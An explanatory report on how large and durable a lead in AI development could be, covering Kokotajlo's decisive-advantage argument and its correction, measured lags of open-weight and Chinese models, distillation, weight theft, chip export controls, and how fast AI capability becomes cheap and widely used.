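Hoarding works only if secrets stay secret and the project can afford not to sell them. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, because people and institutions would still work at their usual speed. He noted that Soviet spies had penetrated the American atomic bomb project, yet the Soviet Union took four more years to build its own bomb. As for money, he pointed to DeepMind, which by 2019 had never made a profit and was costing its parent company about $1 billion a year. England tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology from spreading, but he argued that a whole economy leaks far more than one AI project.

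In his scenario, the leader's advantage shrinks from a year to six months, which he equates with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. Those figures are a little high, because six months at 10 to 100 times the old speed would be worth 5 to 50 years. By his own standard of 30 years, a six-month lead would be decisive only if progress were at least 60 times as fast.

He also considered whether the other projects could form a coalition, sharing their discoveries while keeping them from the leader. He thought this would be hard, because AI research depends on a few exceptional people talking face to face, and pooling that sort of knowledge is harder than controlling trade in goods. If a coalition did succeed, he said, it would itself be a project with a decisive advantage.

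Christiano was not convinced, and replied in a comment on the post. He thought progress depended more on compute, energy and data than on a few gifted people, and expected a coalition to look much like the ordinary world economy. He argued that companies let others use their inventions because customers pay, and that this money pays for further progress. A project that refused to sell would have less to spend and would fall behind. Kokotajlo came to accept part of this argument. He agreed that in an economy growing that fast, investors rich enough to support a secretive project one year might be poor by comparison a few years later.

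A government could get round the problem by taxing the whole AI economy and spending the proceeds on a project that keeps its discoveries secret. Christiano agreed that a major power might pull ahead in technology and eventually win a war easily, but he doubted that a company could. Another commenter noted that a project spending $1 billion a year, about a hundred-thousandth of the world economy, must double about seventeen times to match the world economy, whereas a large country needs only a few doublings. The 30-year figure comes from comparing great powers, so a smaller contender would presumably need a longer lead.

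### Kokotajlo's correction

Kokotajlo later withdrew the third step because of a mistake that none of these critics had found. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he traces the mistake to confusing a lead in ideas with a lead in time. His model showed the lead in ideas growing, but if the leader gets most of its new ideas from the public pool, its lead in time shrinks as progress speeds up.

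Suppose, for example, that an industry finds 100 ideas a year and the leader is 300 ideas ahead, which is three years' worth. Then the pace rises to 1,000 ideas a year, most of them public, and the leader's private advantage grows to 400 ideas. The industry now finds that many in less than five months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need a lead of 3,000 ideas. Kokotajlo concludes that holding a three-year lead throughout such an acceleration is almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one would have been in the twentieth century.

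When a reader suggested that the main claim survived, Kokotajlo agreed, but said that the corrected argument supported almost the opposite conclusion, since it implies "a strong automatic force" against any project gaining a decisive advantage. He added that this force is strong to the extent that progress is spread across many projects.

A decisive lead is still possible after his correction. The first two steps still stand, and he thinks that doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a transition lasting several years would probably be enough to give a single company such a lead. He is also puzzled that history contains so many sudden conquests if leads tend to shrink by themselves. He still expects leaks and spying to speed up less than research does, though he is unsure whether this would outweigh the effect he had missed.

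Another reader asked whether the ability to take over the world should depend on the lead in ideas instead of the lead in time. Kokotajlo replied that it might, and that there was probably a better way to build the model. In the example above, both measures lead to the same conclusion, since thirty years at the old pace is 3,000 ideas and the leader has 400. The leader's prospects therefore depend on what share of its progress comes from work that only it can use. Automated research could greatly raise that share, since the company's own AI systems would make most of the discoveries.

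### Could a follower use the leader's model?

Even if the leader publishes nothing, it may sell access to the AI that makes the discoveries. Parker Whitfill, who co-wrote the study of compute bottlenecks, used this point to question whether self-improvement could secure America's lead over China, a claim he attributes to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Suppose a company uses its sixth model to build its seventh, and the seventh to build its eighth. A rival could then use the eighth to build a ninth and take the lead, spending far less because it never had to develop the seventh or eighth. The leader could try to stop its model from helping competitors, but Whitfill doubted that anyone had shown a legal or technical way to do this.

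This would let a follower avoid most of the 1,600-fold gap, because it would not have to automate research with its own AI first. But the follower would need access to the leader's strongest model, enough use of it to matter, and the chips to train a successor.

The usual reply is that leaders can deny followers access to their best models by keeping them for internal use and selling weaker models, specialised ones or just the products that the best models make. A reader of Kokotajlo's post observed that Google has long made money from its search algorithms without showing them to anyone. A company that does this still has an income, which also answers much of Christiano's objection to hoarding.

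Holding a model back becomes more effective as progress speeds up. If software doubles every three months and a company waits two months before releasing a model, customers get software about 1.6 times worse than the company's own. If software doubles every 11.4 days, the same wait makes customers' software about 40 times worse. The leader would give up two months of sales in either case.

The leader could also release the model but limit how much each customer may use it. An automated research department needs a very large number of AI researchers working at once, so a rival that could run only a few would gain little.

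Companies already face a mild version of this problem. OpenAI says that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained models on the outputs of OpenAI's models, a technique called distillation. OpenAI hides the full reasoning of its reasoning models so that competitors cannot train on it. But keeping a model off the market does not protect it from theft. A rival that stole the model's weights would have the leader's latest work at once and could run as many copies as its chips allowed.

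Bostrom had suggested that a rival with the leader's code would need months to switch to the better approach. In the discussion of Grace's post, a reader asked why the rival couldn't just run the code. Another replied that the code might suit different hardware, and that the rival might be slow to accept that its own approach was losing. Both delays would be minor at the present pace, but at one doubling every 11.4 days, a month's delay would leave the rival about six times further behind.

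Secrecy would also make the lag harder to see. If the leader kept its best models for itself while the follower released everything it had, anyone comparing the two companies' products would underestimate the lag.

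## How far behind the leaders are rival developers, and what sets the gap?

The follower in those examples started four months behind, about as far as the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones in early 2026. Other measurements of followers' lags range from about one month to nearly a year. They differ mostly because they use different tests, but also because the leaders had built models they had not released.

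### Four months or eight points

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were three months behind the frontier on average, as measured by its capabilities index, and in May 2026 it put the lag at four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which the leading model had not been clearly better. The lag was the time since that date.

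The best open-weight model scored 8 points lower than the leader on average. Since the frontier has been rising by about 14 points a year, that gap should mean a lag of nearly seven months.

Most of the difference comes from what Epoch AI counts as catching up. Every score has a margin of error, so Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open-weight model as caught up if the model beat an earlier leader in at least 5% of these recalculations. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the average lag rose to six months.

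The lag is also shorter than the trend implies because progress comes in jumps. In April 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6, and three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. The frontier had passed 151.6 the previous November, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, so Kimi K2.6 was five months behind. Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5, so about 2 of the 8 points between Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 Pro came in that single release and added no time to the lag.

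### Public and private tests

A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks used a simpler method. It measured the time between a closed model first reaching a given score on a benchmark and an open-weight model matching it. In January 2025, for example, DeepSeek's R1 matched several scores that OpenAI's o1-preview had reached in September 2024, a lag of 4.3 months. By this method, open-weight models in 2026 were four to six months behind on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months behind on those with private questions.

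The most likely reason is that developers train towards public benchmarks. They may train their models on similar tasks, or fail to remove the benchmark questions from the training data. Large closed developers probably do less of this, because they have more paying customers to learn from and depend less on benchmark scores.

Flaws in the private tests may explain some of the difference. Testers often run Chinese open-weight models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a faulty set-up there can lower a model's score. OpenAI has also had access to FrontierMath, one of the private tests, and that access could have raised its models' scores.

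The lag may be longer in real work than on any of these tests. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Moonshot's later Kimi K3 may outscore Claude Fable 5 on their own mix of benchmarks, but that they still prefer Fable for daily work. They attribute this largely to the limits of benchmarks and partly to the products Anthropic has built around its model.

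### How far behind in hacking?

The lag matters most immediately in cyber skills, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. Until open-weight models catch up, defenders with access to the best closed models have time to fix the flaws that the closed models can find. After that, attackers can download a similar model and remove its safeguards.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the cyber skills of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports that on 70 short tasks, such as reverse engineering and cryptography, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier.

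AISI also had models attack simulated networks on their own. One of these attacks has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model from nearly seven months earlier. AISI gives the simulations less weight because it has few of them and can't tell whether a stalled model lacks a hacking skill or can't carry out a long plan.

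The resulting range of four to seven months is shorter than the six to ten months AISI measured for most of 2025. But AISI warns that this doesn't show open-weight models will soon match the newest closed ones. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber skills that AISI had seen. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model in cyber when it came out, but that it was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

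The measured gap depends heavily on the test, as Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, shows. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws, and beat both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an October 2026 estimate that the same model was six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's cyber index, which combines many such tests.

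Lyptus Research measured how long the hacking tasks that AI can complete would take a human. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that this length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and that open models are about 5.7 months behind the best closed models. Open models can therefore handle tasks about half as long as the best closed models can.

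### Chinese and American models

Every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has come from the United States. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have been 7 months behind on average, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

In July 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model that beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published and Claude Fable 5 on 12. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) objected in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the 35 included no test of hacking or handling very long texts, and no serious test of mathematics. The blogger used several other methods to estimate how far Chinese models lag behind the US frontier.

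| Comparison | Months |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 and the nearest American models on Artificial Analysis's index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Chinese and American trends on the same index | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 and the nearest American models on Epoch AI's index | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Chinese and American trends on Epoch AI's index | 6.1 |
| Time for Moonshot to match Mythos Preview, if its trend continues | 8.6 |
| Time for Chinese models to match Mythos Preview, if their overall trend continues | 11 |

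The index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, gives more than half its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, which are among Kimi K3's strengths. Epoch AI's index covers a wider range and accounts for how hard each benchmark is. The blogger had to calculate Kimi K3's score on Epoch's index from early results and estimate Mythos Preview's.

The last two rows of the table estimate how long after the release of Mythos Preview in April 2026 Chinese models might match it. The other rows show how long ago American models were as good as Chinese ones are now. If both countries improved at the same steady rate, the two methods would give the same answer. The forward-looking figures are higher partly because Mythos Preview was an unusually large jump. They come closer to measuring how long an advantage lasts, but they are forecasts.

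The measurements also differ on whether followers are catching up. Epoch AI's estimate of the lag for open-weight models rose from three months to four, while AISI's estimate for cyber skills fell. In the analysis of 17 benchmarks, the lag was shortest around January 2025 and has grown since.

Cloutier and colleagues instead find that open-weight models catch up about twice as fast with each generation of AI. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which Cloutier and colleagues treat as the start of the present generation. The second figure would have been six months if the researchers had started from GPT-5.2, which did better on their benchmarks. Matching Opus 4.5 didn't mean reaching the frontier, because Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6 and 4.7 by the time Kimi K2.6 matched it.

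Most of these figures predate the strong American releases of autumn 2026. An illustration by Parekh (2026) in the technology newsletter *AI* shows the American lead growing to nine months, from between three and six.

### Chips and export controls

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two leading Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai), combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that compute is the biggest factor determining which companies can compete at the frontier, because a company with less of it can run fewer experiments, must train smaller models and can serve fewer customers.

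American export controls limit which chips China can buy and which machines it can use to make its own. Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, has a data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates from satellite images that the site has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee.

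Another Chinese site is somewhat larger. The table combines estimates from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* and *Huawei Horinger*. The estimates give capacity as the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

| Data centre | Capacity in 2026 (H100 equivalents) | Share of Colossus 2 | Projected capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,112,000 | 100% | 1,824,000 in early 2027 |
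| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | 123,000 | 11% | 388,000 in mid-to-late 2027 |
| Huawei Horinger | 81,000 | 7% | 141,000 in early 2028 |

Huawei's site at Horinger reached its present size in August 2026. According to Epoch AI, the world's largest AI data centre was about that size in August 2024, and the record has doubled every seven months since. Huawei's site is therefore two years behind the largest, while Chinese models are only months behind the leading models.

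Part of the explanation is that Chinese developers also use foreign chips, some rented in data centres abroad and others smuggled into China. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) cites an estimate that Chinese users will have remote access to the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Epoch AI puts Huawei's entire output for 2026 lower, at 880,000 H100 equivalents, which is less than 4% of Nvidia's.

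Huawei can't easily make up the difference. It is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that with only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China made that year, its output would reach only 11% of Nvidia's. Huawei's chips are also weaker, and Epoch AI expects them to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* adds that the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented, so developers prefer to train on Western chips when they can get them.

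A change in American policy could alter this much faster than new factories could. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, favours keeping the export controls. Its paper *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that if the United States exported three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. But Parekh writes that in November 2026, the American government and AI companies moved to block smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation all at once.

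Data centres would probably still be slow to build even if AI took over software research. Buildings at Horinger have taken about two years on average to get from a shell under construction to full operation, and the one still under construction in August 2026 should open in early 2028. If AI made years of software progress in a few months, the leader and its followers would spend most of that time with the data centres they had at the start.

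### Copying ideas and hiring people

Followers don't have to discover everything themselves. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several companies built their own within months, some with several times less training compute. Just knowing that the approach worked may have helped them, because it made a large effort worthwhile.

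Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold difference in compute. Even a company that understood a new model completely on the day of its release would need about three months to train its own version. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, so copying has not removed their need for research. The leaders can also copy the followers, especially those that publish their models.

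A follower may also be good at inventing things. *GLM-5.3* (2026), from the AI newsletter Interconnects, argues that the simplest explanation for Z.ai's success is that the company is very good at its work. Z.ai's GLM models go back to 2021, so it has more experience than nearly anyone else in the industry.

Researchers carry ideas with them when they change jobs, and some have left OpenAI for the French company Mistral. But the richest companies can usually outbid the others. Epoch AI puts typical pay for junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic at around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there, so hiring may help the leaders more than it helps Chinese companies.

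If AI took over the research, a follower could copy ideas faster, because its own AI could read papers, guess at methods and test them. The follower would still need time to train the resulting model, and the leader might publish much less.

Hiring would stay at human pace. Suppose a researcher leaves the leading company and starts work at a rival three months later. If software doubled every 11.4 days, as in Forethought's median case, the leader's would have doubled eight times by then. At the recent pace of one doubling every three months, eight doublings would take two years. The researcher might also understand less of the leader's work than researchers do now, because AI systems would have done most of it.

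### Training on the leader's outputs

Epoch AI considers distillation the most convincing explanation of how companies with little compute stay close to the frontier. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training their models on the outputs of its Claude models. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have obtained 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) this way. By comparison, about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 into a smaller model.

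Larger distilled models retain more of the stronger model's ability. R1, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored 72.6%, and a 1.5-billion-parameter one scored 28.9%.

Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation lets a company get close to frontier abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. The savings can be much larger for narrow skills. Distilled models may also do better on benchmarks than in general use. To reason well across many kinds of task, a model usually has to learn from its own trial and error, so a company that uses distillation must still arrange and pay for that training.

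The blogger scaling01 noticed that Chinese companies had been improving faster than American ones on Artificial Analysis's index since about August to October 2025, and considered distillation a possible cause. But the same pattern could appear without distillation, because following is easier than leading, because companies train their models to score well on the index, or because the comparison used the two Chinese companies that were improving fastest.

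Distillation could speed up along with AI, since a model generates the training data and the rest of the work is computing. But it works only while the leader lets outsiders use a model better than their own.

### Stealing the model

A rival that steals a model's weights can use the model without training anything first. Measurements of the lag can't show how much theft has helped rivals so far, because they compare what models can do, not how developers made them.

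Kokotajlo expected spying to speed up less than research does. That seems right for recruiting an employee as a spy, but less so for hacking, where AI can do more and more of the work. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. This doesn't show that AI could steal a leading model's weights. The simulated networks in AISI's tests had no active defenders, and an AI company could use its own best models to protect its systems.

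Theft could therefore speed up more than any other way of catching up. But the thief would get only the latest version at the time, and would soon fall behind again without enough chips to improve it.

### Keeping the best models back

Most measurements of the lag compare released models, but companies often have a better model in use internally. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and Anthropic announced the model on 7 April. In June it released Fable 5, which scaling01 thinks is probably a smaller model distilled from Mythos Preview. The public got a model of that class about three and a half months after Anthropic's staff did. A follower four months behind Anthropic's public models could therefore have been seven or eight months behind the company's internal ones.

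Adding the leader's whole release delay can overstate the gap, because followers also take time to release their models. In August 2026, for example, Z.ai was giving only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3. The right amount to add is how much longer the leader waits than the follower. The blogger guesses that more thorough safety testing by American companies adds about a month to the real gap.

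Long delays between training and release have happened before. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They estimate the delay between Mythos and Fable 5 at 114 days, assuming that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February.

Holding a model back also denies followers a better model to distil. Axios reports that some American companies are slowing their releases because of security risks, while Chinese companies continue releasing theirs. If the gap between public models narrows, it could be because the leaders are releasing less rather than because the followers have learned more.

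Some of this delay would still depend on how fast people act, because they decide whom to trust with a dangerous model, and customers need time to fix the flaws it finds. AI could speed up the testing, but a leader might delay release longer if it gained more from using its best model for research than from selling it.

### Would followers keep up with automated research?

Chinese and open-weight developers have stayed within months of the frontier with far less compute than the leaders, partly because ideas and training material reach them about as fast as the leaders produce them. If research sped up, chips and hiring would not keep pace, and distillation would depend on what the leader chose to sell.

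In Forethought's equations, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute would move at about a quarter of the leader's pace. If the leader took twelve months to reach the ceiling, this follower would take about 48. If it also started four months late, it would finish about 40 months behind. If distillation were worth a threefold increase in compute, the follower would move at about half the leader's pace and, with the same late start, finish about 17 months behind. These figures assume constant speeds and no other help from the leader's discoveries. They suggest that today's lag is a reasonable guide to how much later than the leader a follower would automate its research, but a poor guide to how far behind it would be a year later.

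A shortage of chips matters much less among the richest companies. Epoch AI found that five American firms, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the AI computing power it tracked at the end of 2025, and AI developers can rent from some of them. OpenAI and Anthropic have followed almost the same path on Artificial Analysis's index. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If either company automated its research first, the other would have enough chips to follow at a similar pace, and American export controls would not restrict it.

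## How quickly does an AI capability become cheap and widely used, and does that even things out?

Very few people or companies will ever train a leading AI model, so what matters for everyone else is how soon they can afford to use one. By most estimates, the price of a given level of AI capability has been falling faster than Kurzweil's rule of 50% a year. But the best AI has been getting more expensive to run, and people who can buy only a little AI are at a disadvantage to those who can buy a lot.

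### From $1,000 to $1

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. Working for Epoch AI, they looked for the cheapest way to reach each score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. They estimate that this cost fell four times as fast as the cost of DNA sequencing and six times as fast as the cost of computing.

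One of the tests was GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology at PhD level. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on it for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for four hundredths of a cent a question. The price fell 725-fold, or about 80-fold a year, which is far above the average because prices fall fastest when a score is new. Roodman and Bye found that prices fall 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest the first company to reach a level of performance can briefly charge extra for it, until competitors arrive.

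In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that costs fell more slowly, by 5- to 10-fold a year, between April 2024 and November 2025. They calculated cost by multiplying the number of tokens each model used on a test by the price per token, and kept only the models that no earlier model had beaten on both cost and score.

They also separated the causes of the fall in prices. Anyone can host an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. If models in general get cheaper faster than open-weight ones, the difference probably comes from shrinking profit margins. Dividing the fall for open-weight models by the fall in hardware prices leaves the part due to better algorithms. The table shows this calculation using their estimates for GPQA Diamond and AIME, the mathematics competition. The three factors multiply to give the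 total, apart from rounding.

| Test | Total yearly fall | Algorithms | Hardware | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 3.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| AIME | 11.7-fold | 3.3 | 1.4 | 2.5 |

The totals could be too high or too low by a factor of about two. On a third test, of software engineering, Gundlach and colleagues had too few models to rule out that the price had stayed the same.

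One reader of the Epoch AI article objected that AI companies sell at a loss, so investors may be paying for part of the fall in prices. Open-weight models provide some evidence against this. Their price fell more than fourfold a year on both tests, and a company that hosts somebody else's model has no training costs to recover and little reason to sell below cost for long.

Prices across the whole market have fallen much more slowly. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimated the ability of 782 models from their benchmark scores and compared the prices of equally able models at different dates. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at constant ability fell about 40% a year, with a margin of error from 10% to 59%. Companies cut the prices of models already on sale by only about 7% a year. Nearly all of the saving came from new models that could do more at a similar price.

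Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, found the same pattern on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many companies. They estimate that the price of a given level of ability falls by about 70% a year.

At Kurzweil's rate, where the price halves every year, something that costs $1,000 would cost about $1 after ten years, because ten halvings divide the price by 1,024. If the price falls by a factor of f each year, the same drop takes ln(1,000)/ln(f) years.

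| Source of the rate | Yearly fall | Years from $1,000 to $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | 13-fold | 2.7 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, upper figure | 10-fold | 3.0 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, lower figure | 5-fold | 4.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 70% | 5.7 |
| Kurzweil | 50% | 10.0 |
| Zhu | 40% | 13.5 |

The first three rows describe a buyer who has a fixed task and switches to whichever model does it most cheaply. Zhang and Zhu's estimates cover models on sale, many of which were never the cheapest option for any task. A buyer who stayed with one model whose price fell 7% a year would need about a century.

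The faster rates are more relevant to whether poorer users catch up, since people with little money have good reason to switch to cheaper models. But even these rates may overstate how fast prices fall. When Zhu dropped six benchmarks whose questions might have leaked into training data, the ranking of the models barely changed, but the estimated price fall roughly halved under two of the three methods. The same problem could affect any estimate that holds a benchmark score fixed, because a cheap model trained on similar questions can match an older model's score without matching its ability.

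A benchmark also leaves out much of what a real job costs. Another reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that the buyer also pays for failed attempts, checking, and the person who approves the result. That reader expected the price of finished, trustworthy work to fall much more slowly. Zhu's data don't establish that the price per completed task has fallen at all, even before counting human checking. But they cover only 14 of the 87 models behind the 13-fold figure, too few to contradict it.

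### Frontier performance on a home computer

A person who can run a model at home doesn't need a supplier. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier on several measures. A copy of the original analysis on Longterm Wiki puts the lag at 6 to 12 months for an Nvidia RTX 5090, a gaming card that cost under $2,500. The lag in ordinary use may be somewhat longer, according to the analysis, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks.

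It is less clear whether this still held in late 2026. Open-weight models were only about four months behind the frontier that spring, but that figure is for the best open-weight models of any size, while the home-computer comparison covered models of up to 40 billion parameters. It is also unclear how long models that small will take to match the strong American releases of the autumn. A lag of about a year is still a reasonable guess for benchmark scores, but it is more doubtful for real work.

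Epoch AI thought that billions of people would have access to models that can run on a personal computer. This seems optimistic given the card's price, since more than four in ten people aged ten or over in low-income countries don't own a mobile phone. Many more people could use such a model online, but they would again depend on a supplier to run it.

### Why the best AI gets dearer

Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running whichever model held the record on each test rose 3- to 18-fold a year. This cost can rise even as each token gets cheaper, because the newest models use many more tokens to reason before they answer, and the buyer pays for all of them. If computing gets ten times cheaper but a slightly better answer takes a hundred times as much computing, the better answer costs ten times as much. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 on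 its high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles.

To see how the two trends combine, suppose the best AI costs $1 a task today and the cost of using the best AI triples every year. Suppose also any given level of ability gets ten times cheaper each year after it first appears.

| Years from now | Cost of today's best ability | Cost of the best ability at that date | Lag of someone who still spends $1 a task |
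|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 | $1 | None |
| 1 | 10 cents | $3 | 4 months |
| 2 | 1 cent | $9 | 8 months |
| 3 | 0.1 cents | $27 | 12 months |

In year 3, the best model of year 2 costs 90 cents, down from $9, so a dollar buys AI that is about a year old. A person with a dollar to spend gets much better AI every year but falls about four months further behind the best model. If the cost of the best model rose 18-fold a year instead of threefold, the lag would grow by nearly seven months a year.

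A bigger budget postpones the problem. A user with $1,000 to spend on each task could keep buying the best version for a little over six years in the first case, but for less than two and a half years in the second. This closely matches Ting's complaint that the cheap and the best versions both improve while the gap between them stays wide. Kurzweil's four stages describe the second column of the table, where today's best ability becomes almost free, but leave out the third column.

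The example assumes that both trends continue, but the evidence for rising costs is thin. It comes from a handful of record-setting models on each test, while companies were switching to reasoning models. Such a switch might raise costs sharply for a couple of years but no further.

Paying more didn't always buy much, either. On AIME, models that cost 10 cents to test roughly matched the level of $1 models from three months earlier, so ten times the money bought a lead of about three months. Higher spending was associated with about half of the progress on GPQA Diamond, but much less on AIME and in software engineering.

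Gundlach and colleagues think that access to the best AI may become concentrated among people and organisations with large budgets if its cost keeps rising. They note that many ordinary consumers could still use the best available models when they wrote. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports posted prices ranging from 1 cent to $150 per million input tokens, a 15,000-fold difference. The most expensive model on that list was OpenAI's o1-pro, which newer and cheaper models have since overtaken, so price is at best a rough guide to quality.

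### Who uses AI, and how much

Most of the world's working-age people do not yet use AI, despite its low price. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 17.8% of them used it in the first quarter of 2026, up from 16.3%. The share was highest in the United Arab Emirates, at 70.1%. The United States ranked 21st, at 31.3%, even though American companies had built every model at the frontier since 2023.

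If the share of working-age people worldwide who use AI kept rising by 1.5 percentage points a quarter, it would reach half by about 2031. Adoption often speeds up before it levels off, so this could easily happen sooner. Either way, it would be quick compared with mobile phones, which took 29 years from the first commercial service to reach 50 subscriptions per 100 people.

The gap in AI use between rich and poor countries has been growing. In an earlier report, Microsoft found that AI use had grown nearly twice as fast in the Global North, broadly the richer countries, as in the Global South, and had reached 24.7% of working-age people in the North. The gap may eventually narrow, as the gap in phone subscriptions between the richest and poorest countries started to do after widening for about a decade.

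Microsoft bases these figures on anonymised activity on its own platforms, which it scales up to each country's population. According to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026), countries with too little data, including many in sub-Saharan Africa, get the average for their region. The figures are therefore least reliable for some of the countries where the question of access matters most.

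They are also counts of people, like Griliches's counts of corn fields, so they don't measure how much each person uses AI. Microsoft applies a minimum level of activity, but Our World in Data notes that the minimum covers everything Microsoft tracks, not time spent with AI. Someone who tries a chatbot a few times may count the same as someone who relies on AI all day. A simple count of firms would have the same problem, since both an office with a few chatbot subscriptions and a company whose agents write most of its code would count as adopters.

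There is less evidence on how intensively people use AI, but it suggests that use by the heaviest users has grown very fast. Traffic on OpenRouter rose from 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, nearly 14,000-fold. Some of this growth reflects the marketplace becoming more popular, but Zhang and colleagues point out that OpenRouter's traffic grew no faster than the number of tokens Google reports processing across all its products. The number of AI users can't have grown nearly that much, so the amount of AI work done for each user must have risen enormously. Half of the OpenRouter traffic that can be sorted by purpose is programming, where agents can run for hours without a person typing anything.

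In the October 2026 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Elliot Stewart reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled and that OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding has risen sharply. AI developers use their own products too, and may well be among the heaviest users.

### A thousand copies

Even when nearly everyone has AI, money continues to make a difference, because people can buy AI work in almost any quantity. Someone with a thousand times the money can run a thousand times as many copies of the same model, and falling prices don't change that ratio. This is different from phones, where money stops making much difference once nearly everyone has one, because a second phone adds little to the first.

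A thousand copies of an AI won't usually achieve a thousand times as much as one, because they get in each other's way or repeat each other's work. Under Forethought's assumption about duplicated research, a thousandfold increase in effort makes research about 63 times as fast, which is still a very large advantage.

Extra money can buy better answers as well as more of them. A user can let a model reason for longer, or run it many times and keep the best result. OpenAI spent $3,000 on a single puzzle this way. Two people with access to the same model may therefore get work of quite different quality.

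The largest buyers spend far more on computing than someone running AI at home. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026. That would buy four million gaming cards, at $2,500 each, of the kind that can run a year-old level of AI at home.

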